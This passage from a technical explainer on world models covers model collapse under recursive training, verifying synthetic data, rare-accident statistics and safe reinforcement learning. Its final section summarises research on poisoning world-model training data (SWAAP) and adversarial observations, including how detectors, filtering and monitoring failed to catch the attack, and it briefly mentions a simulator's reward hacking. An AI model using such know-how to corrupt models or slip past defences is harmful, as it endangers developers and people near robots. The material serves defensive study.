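Practising on badly checked synthetic tasks may make an agent worse, but it doesn't change the generator that produced the tasks. Nearly all the methods described so far likewise avoid training the model on its own output. Dyna and MBPO, for example, fit their models only to real transitions. If a developer merged the imagined transitions with the real ones, the model would start to learn from its own predictions, and errors that otherwise compound only within a single rollout would carry over into every later one.

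### A bell curve refitted 100 times

The simplest generator is a normal distribution. We can fit one to 100 real measurements of a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the data most probable. We then draw 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones, fit a normal distribution to the new ones, and repeat.

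The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. The samples are closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the estimate is, on average, 99/100 of the true variance. Each round starts from the previous estimate, so the expected variance after t rounds is 0.99ᵗ. It is 0.90 after ten rounds and 0.37 after 100.

A few runs with large variances pull this average up, and the median run keeps only about 13% of the variance after 100 rounds. The fitted mean also moves randomly each round. Its expected squared error equals the loss in expected variance, which is 0.63 after 100 rounds. The curve therefore narrows and typically ends up about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from the true mean.

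Rare events disappear early. In the real data, a value more than three standard deviations from the mean appears about once in 370 draws. If the fitted mean stays correct and the variance shrinks at its average rate, such a value appears about once in 620 draws after ten rounds and once in 1.4 million after 100. A model that stores a separate probability for each event can lose a rare event in a single round. An event with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples. If it doesn't appear, the refitted model gives it a probability of 0, so it can't appear in any later round.

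Something similar would happen to the icy cell in the maze, where the agent slides one time in five. Suppose that in every round the model refits its table to ten new imagined crossings. Eventually all ten will have the same outcome, and from then on the table will predict either that the agent always slides or that it never does. The chance of ending with "never" is 80%. Every run ends with a wrong model, even though the predicted probability of a slide, averaged over many runs, is still 20%.

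### Church towers and jackrabbits

The current debate goes back to a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* defines *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse the model loses information about rare events, and in late collapse it converges to a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance.

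Their theorem about the normal distribution uses an unbiased estimator of the variance, which divides by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance therefore stays at 1, but the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. Both are possible because ever fewer runs, with ever larger variances, keep the average at 1. The expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this growth comes from the wandering mean, not the loss of the tails.

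In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which formed a new dataset of the same size. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

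They measured *perplexity* on real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model predicts as well as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse, although they still learned part of the task. The paper gives the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to interpret when the first model's perplexity was 34. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, in the 2023 preprint's version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell, and levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

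The generated text deteriorated visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that it would never have produced. A penalty on repeated phrases made the deterioration worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

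Part of the narrowing may come from beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, which removes variety even when the dataset is large. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the sampling effect that shrinks the bell curve.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In the experiment above, each synthetic dataset replaced the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding each new dataset to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Although these stories are synthetic, they serve as the real data here because they come from outside the retraining loop. After each round, the latest model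 generated a new set of stories as large as the original.

The table shows the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better:

| Model | First model | Fourth, data added | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampled at a temperature of 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

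The second row supports the suspicion about beam search, since a low temperature also favours probable text and made replacement far more damaging. The slight improvement when data accumulate may be due to extra training, since later models had more data and so took more training steps. It therefore doesn't show that the generated stories taught the models anything new.

Accumulation also gives later models larger datasets, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the replacement dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. The small GPT-2's loss still rose, to 2.18 in the fourth round, so keeping the older data matters apart from its effect on dataset size.

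They explain the difference with linear regression, in which each new model learns from labels that the previous model generated with fresh noise. Let the first model's expected error be E. After n rounds, the expected error is

replacement: E × n

accumulation: E × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²)

Under replacement, each round adds its full noise to the error already in the model. Under accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the training set when added, so the squared error they contribute is smaller by a factor of i². These contributions add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original with replacement and 1.6 times with accumulation. In the control with growing synthetic sets, it is about 5.2 times the original and still rising slowly.

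The two papers' results are compatible, since both show that models deteriorate when synthetic data replace the real data. Shumailov and colleagues also tried keeping a random 10% of the original text in each generation and found only minor degradation. The two groups disagree more about which procedure resembles what developers will do.

A bounded error can still be harmful. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

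### How much real data is enough

The bell curve also keeps much more of its variance when data accumulate. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that if the process starts with n real samples and discards nothing, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the true value. With 100 real samples, this lower bound is 98%, compared with an expected 37% after 100 rounds of replacement.

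Accumulation alone preserves the first estimate without making it more accurate. The fit can approach the truth only if fresh real data keep arriving. In each round, the new real data make up some share of all the data collected so far. Turgeman and Tirer found that the fit converges to the truth if the sum of these shares over all rounds is infinite, and otherwise it doesn't.

If all batches are the same size, batch t makes up 1/t of the data so far. Suppose 1% of every batch is real. Measured as shares of the data so far, the real samples added in each new batch sum to 0.01 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …). This sum grows without limit, which is enough for the error to shrink to zero. If the real share of each batch also shrinks like 1/t, the sum is finite and some error remains forever. The learner doesn't need to know which samples are real.

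However, convergence can be too slow to be useful. When more than half of each batch is synthetic, the mean converges more slowly than it would on real data. With 99% synthetic data, the expected error of the mean shrinks in round t by a fraction of only about 0.01/t. Halving its squared error then takes about 2⁵⁰ (a million billion) times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when the batches are purely real. Turgeman and Tirer therefore see a practical use for detecting and removing synthetic data.

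### The dispute since 2025

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse, some only an error that grows without limit, and others the loss of rare cases. The same curve can therefore count as collapse in one paper but not in another. Schaeffer and colleagues take the threat to rare cases seriously, but argue that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, because developers don't throw away their real data.

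Accumulating data doesn't protect every kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the reassuring result from simple examples to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, provided they satisfy standard smoothness conditions. These models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data goes to zero. The paper also constructs artificial cases, without those conditions, in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of failing, even though all the real data is still in the training set.

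In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) report a more pessimistic result, that larger training sets can stop improving a model when even 1% of the data is synthetic. A constant bias illustrates why. If 1% of the labels are 5 units too high, a fitted average will be 0.05 units too high however many labels there are. Barzilai and Shamir note that the paper's analysis involves no retraining loop. The bad data comes from a fixed source, and the bound on accumulated error doesn't remove such a bias.

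Results from larger language models are mixed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. When a third of the data consisted of web pages rephrased by another model, training at large data budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse than models trained on web text. A plausible reason for the difference is that each rephrased page started from a real document, while the textbooks started from little more than keywords. These experiments cover only one round of synthetic data, so they don't show what happens over repeated rounds.

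Keeping a constant share of real data in each round is also a weaker safeguard against collapse than keeping all earlier data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines generators trained in each round on fresh real data and samples from the current model. With only 10% real data, the generated distribution kept spreading out, so collapse doesn't always mean a loss of variance.

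*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can also avoid collapse when it trains only on another model's output, as long as that other model draws on stable sources. The risk comes from loops of models that have no reliable source to learn from.

### Checking the output before training on it

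Retraining a model on its own output can improve the model, not only avoid collapse, if something outside the model selects the data. For example, a proof checker adds information about the rules of logic, and unit tests add information about what the programmer wanted the code to do. The data-processing argument doesn't rule out these gains, because the selected data depend on more than what the model has learned. Self-play under the known rules of a game works for the same reason.

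*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked generated examples did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 examples. When a perfect verifier selected the examples, accuracy nearly doubled. That verifier compared each answer with the correct solution, so the new model could have been trained on the solutions directly. The method is more useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

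Real checks are imperfect, and a generator that learns from them for long enough will adopt their faults. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression with a verifier that only answers yes or no. In the long run, the estimate converges to the centre of the verifier's range of plausible values. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's centre is 10.5. A generator that starts at 13 will improve, with its error falling from 3 to 0.5, but one that starts at 10.2 will eventually get worse, with its error rising from 0.2 to 0.5.

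Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. With a verifier, the digits became sharp and looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, but without one they degenerated. The researchers report that experiments with a 135-million-parameter language model trained to summarise news articles also agree with the theory.

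Checks mattered as much on WildAWM's synthetic computers, where training barely helped without the requirement that checkers and judges agree. However, WildAWM trained the language model to imitate solutions to synthetic tasks rather than retraining it on its own output.

### When the model is its own judge

Suppose the generator in the bell-curve example also supplies the check, and in each round keeps only the half of its samples to which it assigns the highest probability. The variance falls to 14% of its starting value in one round, a loss that the unfiltered loop reaches on average after 194 rounds. If the aim is to preserve the distribution, a check that favours samples to which the model already assigns high probability is therefore worse than no check.

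For questions with one right answer, the result depends on how often the model is already right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of its attempts and another in 40%, and gives the same wrong answer to a question every time it misses. If developers train it on its more frequent answer to each question, it will move towards 100% correct on the first and 0% on the second. Training on its own judgements can make a model more consistent, but the model can't identify the question where its usual answer is wrong unless it can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one, for example by multiplying two proposed factors of a large number.

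The experimental evidence here is weaker. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that self-refinement of text routinely stops helping after a few iterations, and that flawed reflection can reinforce a model's mistakes. However, it cites these findings from other work and gives no figures. The reward hacking by the Qwen Team's simulator is a more concrete warning, although the simulator's judge was another language model.

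### World models trained on their own rollouts

There is little direct evidence of such drift in world models. The experiments on repeated retraining mostly concern text, images and molecules, and most studies of error in world models follow a single rollout. *Clean Forcing* (2026), for example, corrects video models without using real video. It reduced a measure of drift by 48% in an interactive world model and by 60% in a driving model, though the corrected driving videos also had 17% less motion, which may account for some of the improvement. This shows that self-generated video can help correct a model, but not what happens when each corrected model produces the training data for the next.

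There is reason to expect the same problems in a world model. It also estimates probabilities from finite samples, so it could lose the slides on the icy cell just as the table does. An outside check on single transitions wouldn't prevent this, because crossing the ice without sliding is possible. The check would accept every such crossing, even if the model had stopped producing slides.

A policy that trains in the model could make the drift much faster, because it chooses which transitions the model imagines. Suppose the maze model contains the false opening beside the goal. The agent tries the opening once in the real maze and hits the barrier, but it has already passed through it 999 times in imagination. A table fitted to the merged data puts the probability of passing through at 99.9%, so the one real observation barely corrects the error.

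Developers of agents can avoid this more easily than developers who collect text from the web, because they know where each transition came from. They only have to label transitions as real or imagined when they store them, and exclude the imagined ones when they refit the model. Labeling is harder for a video generator that learns from internet footage, because other generators may have produced some of that footage.

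## Hazards missing from the data and deliberately corrupted models

Keeping imagined transitions out of the training data stops a model from learning its own mistakes, but real transitions alone can still omit the most important event. In the maze with the open stairwell, the agent falls on one trip in a thousand, which is too rare to show in its average return and may be too rare to appear in the data at all.

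### An accident that 500 episodes miss

Suppose a delivery robot has an accident in one episode in 1,000, independently of the others, and its developers record 500 episodes. The chance that the record contains no accident is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If it doesn't contain one, a model that estimates probabilities by counting outcomes gives an accident a probability of zero, so a million imagined episodes will show none. Training on those episodes won't teach a policy to slow down where accidents happen.

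Developers whose data does include an accident also get a poor estimate. There is about a 30% chance that 500 episodes contain exactly one accident, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 500, twice the true rate of 1 in 1,000. The estimate is zero if there are no accidents and even higher if there is more than one.

A neural network might predict an accident it has never seen, by generalising from near misses or from pretraining on videos of other machines. But a test on held-out recordings can't show whether that prediction is right, because those recordings probably lack the accident too. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, argues that a model's average error in use is high when the agent meets many states that were rare in training, and that failures in those states tend to do the most harm.

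### The rule of three

A record of 500 episodes without an accident is still evidence of safety, and we can work out how much. If the accident rate is p, then n independent episodes are all free of accidents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If n independent real episodes contain no accident, the accident rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no accidents would have been less than 5%.

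| Real episodes without an accident | Upper bound on the accident rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

For the delivery robot, the bound after 500 clean episodes is six times the true rate. A single accident among the n episodes would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. The rule also assumes that the policy and conditions stay the same, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero whenever training changes the policy.

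Imagined episodes can't count towards n. Each real episode gives the environment another chance to produce the accident, while an imagined one only draws from the model again. A million clean imagined episodes do establish a bound of 3 in a million, but on the accident rate in the model. To reach the real rate, one has to add the most by which the two can differ. For episodes of T steps and a largest one-step error of δ, the overlap argument behind the simulation lemma gives

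real accident rate ≤ accident rate in the model + 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ

More imagined episodes make the first term more precise but do not change the rest. If an episode lasts 100 steps, δ must be about 1 in 100,000 for the added part to fall to 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, ruling out an unseen outcome that rare takes about 300,000 real visits to a single state-action pair. Running the policy for 300,000 real steps instead would give the robot 3,000 episodes, enough to bound the accident rate at 1 in 1,000 without any model.

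An imagined accident is more useful than an imagined success, because developers can recreate the situation under controlled conditions and see whether the danger is real.

### Practising dangerous actions without harm

If the model does contain a hazard, such as a barrier, an agent can hit the barrier thousands of times in imagination to learn how close it can safely pass.

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added this kind of practice to DreamerV3. Their world model predicts a *cost* as well as a reward, for example 1 for every step in which a car is in a collision. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return J_R whose expected total cost J_C stays within a budget b. A common way to do this is to maximise

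J_R − λ (J_C − b)

and to adjust the weight λ during training, raising it while the cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. Developers then choose how much cost to tolerate instead of guessing the right penalty.

One version of SafeDreamer trains its policy this way in imagined rollouts of 15 steps. Another plans when it acts. It simulates hundreds of action sequences, drops those whose predicted cost is over budget and ranks the rest by reward. If too few sequences meet the budget, it ranks all of them by cost alone.

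On five camera-based tasks in which simulated robots must avoid obstacles, the first version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method of the same type, at 94.3% less cost. Two racing tasks allow a comparison with ordinary DreamerV3:

| Task | Reward, DreamerV3 | Reward, SafeDreamer | Cost, DreamerV3 | Cost, SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing, with a cost for skidding | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
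| FormulaOne, a track with barriers | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.4 | 0.43 |

Skidding nearly disappeared with almost no loss of reward, but on the FormulaOne track, making the agent safer reduced its reward by about a fifth. Huang and colleagues call the final costs "nearly zero", which is fair by the standards of these benchmarks. But in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car still spent an average of 2.2 steps per trip in a collision or off the road, although it reached its destination in all ten tests. The cost budget was also above zero in the camera-based tasks, because the learned cost model predicts a small cost even in perfectly safe states, and with a budget of zero the planner might have rejected every plan.

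SafeDreamer also has accidents while it learns, because its model learns about collisions from the ones that happen as it acts in the environment. On the FormulaOne track, the cost came close to zero only after 1.5 million steps. All the tests ran in simulators, where collisions did no damage, so the results don't show whether the constraint would hold after transfer to a physical robot.

*SafeDojo* (2026) gets its collisions from a physics simulator instead. Its developers trained a video model and a *safety head*, a small network that predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. For each group of tasks, they trained both on 750 simulated trajectories with a collision and 750 without. The policy then practised entirely in generated video. For tests on a real Franka arm, the developers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones.

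On simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target object, SafeDojo's rate of *safe success* (finishing the task without touching an obstacle) was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best of six other methods. One of those was WoVR, which has no safety constraint. When the obstacle was further away, in the path of the arm, SafeDojo was only competitive with the best model-free method. Training had not included this arrangement. On five tasks with the real arm, SafeDojo had the highest average rate of safe success. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but only for a kind of hazard that people knew about and could stage 750 times in a simulator.

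The constraint also allows sustained contact in some rollouts. SafeDojo scores each imagined rollout by averaging the predicted contact probability over its 16 riskiest steps, and it requires the average score across rollouts to be at most 0.2. Even if the safety head is always right, a policy can meet this requirement by touching an obstacle for 16 steps in one rollout out of five and touching nothing in the other four. Its average score is then exactly 0.2.

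Methods that limit an average share this weakness. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, constrained learning doesn't guarantee that any single trajectory is safe, and approximation errors can push even the expected cost over its limit. Robots therefore still need a safeguard that checks each action as they carry it out.

A world model can provide some of that protection. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm practise on real objects while a model trained on demonstrations of both failures and successes predicted what would happen a few steps ahead. If the predicted risk of a failure needing human help exceeded a threshold, a separate recovery policy chose the action. Across three tasks, including pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, such failures fell by 73.1% during practice, while performance rose by 11.3% on average.

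That still leaves about 27 failures for every 100 there would have been. The model and the recovery policy also stay fixed while the main policy keeps learning, so it may reach situations where the model's warnings are unreliable. A kind of failure that nobody demonstrated may set off no warning.

### Testing policies in generated video

Developers can also use a world model only to test a policy trained elsewhere. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared such tests with more than 1,600 physical trials of a two-armed robot. The team adapted Veo 2, a general video generator, to predict what the robot's four cameras would show during a given series of movements. Eight versions of a policy then attempted five tasks in generated video, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second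 attempt succeeded.

The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones, but the predictions were too low. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error, and would still be a perfect 1 if every predicted rate were half the real one. The tests are therefore useful for choosing between policies but not for estimating how often one will succeed.

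The team measured ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this metric considers every other policy that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate, or 0 if there are no such policies. It then averages these values over all the policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and the model swaps the last two. The values are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which average about 0.07. The metric measures how much the reversed rankings matter in the environment, which is one of the two things ε-exploitability measures.

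The team also tested unfamiliar scenes. They used an image editor to change the starting picture, adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would lower its performance least and the new object most. Across the four kinds of change, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86. The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 about one time in 14. Comparisons of five policies under each change also gave strong correlations, especially for the cloth and the toys. The policies were hard to tell apart with new objects because they all did badly.

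None of these policies had trained in the video model, so none had adapted to its errors. The good agreement therefore doesn't show that the model would also rank policies correctly after they had trained in it. *WorldGym* reports a similarly high correlation for robot policies that start from real camera frames, with a vision-language model instead of human judges.

For the safety tests, the team wrote scenes that contain a hazard and an ambiguous request. They left out plainly dangerous requests, since a filter can reject those without running the policy. In one scene, someone asks the robot to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand is near it, and the gripper touches the hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop with scissors still inside. The robot behaved the same way when the team repeated these scenes with real props.

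This approach can cover hazards missing from the data because a person or a language model adds the hazard to the picture. The video model only has to show where the arms go, which it has learned from a large amount of robot data, and not how a laptop screen breaks. But the approach can find only the dangers that someone thought of. The team gives examples but no rates, so it is unclear how often the video showed a false danger or missed a real one. The model also has trouble with small objects and close contact, and in one video an object appears from nowhere. Many accidents involve close contact or take longer than eight seconds to develop.

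For vehicles, the team points to GAIA-3, a world model from the driving company Wayve, as parallel work on safety testing in edited scenes.

### Corrupted data and altered observations

The errors described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also cause errors deliberately by corrupting the model's training data or altering what the agent observes.

The result can resemble model exploitation, but the errors behind ordinary exploitation come mostly from gaps in uncorrupted data, which new data can fill. An attacker can put errors where data are plentiful. If all the networks in an ensemble learn from the same corrupted record, they may agree on the false prediction, so neither pessimism nor a detector based on disagreement would help. Collecting more data doesn't help either if it passes through the same compromised log. Comparing imagined with real returns can still reveal the problem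 if the attacker can't also alter the test results.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, measured how much damage corrupted data can do. Their attack, SWAAP, targets a model that developers have already trained and are updating with new recordings. The main tests used TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model. It had learned from a million clean transitions, and the update added 5,000, of which the attack altered at most a tenth. These are the average returns on four of the twelve simulated tasks:

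| Task | Clean data | Random alterations | SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 |
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 |
| Arm pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 |

SWAAP lowered the return by 4% to 25% across the twelve tasks. On two of them, random alterations lowered it more than SWAAP did.

Hu and colleagues tested defences at three stages:

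- *Before the update*, a detector added up unusual prediction errors along each recording. On two tasks its AUROC was 0.51 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. It did much better, at 0.86, against a cruder version of the attack.
- *During the update*, a training method discarded the fifth of the transitions that fitted worst. This made the attack more damaging on the walking task, perhaps because the method discarded clean transitions and kept altered ones.
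- *After the update*, monitoring compared the model's predictions with what happened. On the dog task, the relative error rose from 5.2% to 6.4%. A developer could notice such an increase, but the robot would already be acting on the corrupted model.

Adding more clean recordings to the update weakened the attack but didn't stop it. These results are close to a worst case, since the attacker in the main tests knew the model's exact parameters, and they come only from simulation. SWAAP lowers performance in general, and Hu and colleagues didn't try to make an agent perform a particular harmful action. They also didn't design any of the defences specifically for this attack, so better ones may exist.

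Altered observations can give a model a wrong estimate of the current state even when its knowledge of the environment is correct. An agent that judges each camera image separately recovers as soon as it gets a clean one, but many world models carry a memory from step to step, so one altered image can affect later predictions. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* that an attacker can mislead a policy by interfering only with the part of the model that processes images, and that the model's memory can amplify a change to a single image.

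How far the error spreads depends on the model. In a small experiment, Parmar compared the error one step after an altered observation with the error in a system without memory. The error was 2.26 times as large in one model and 0.65 times as large in another, whose memory evidently damped the disturbance. Further training on altered observations reduced the effect in the first model by 59.5%. Parmar also found that altered observations changed the actions of a trained DreamerV3 model, but this doesn't show how much harm they would do in a complete task.
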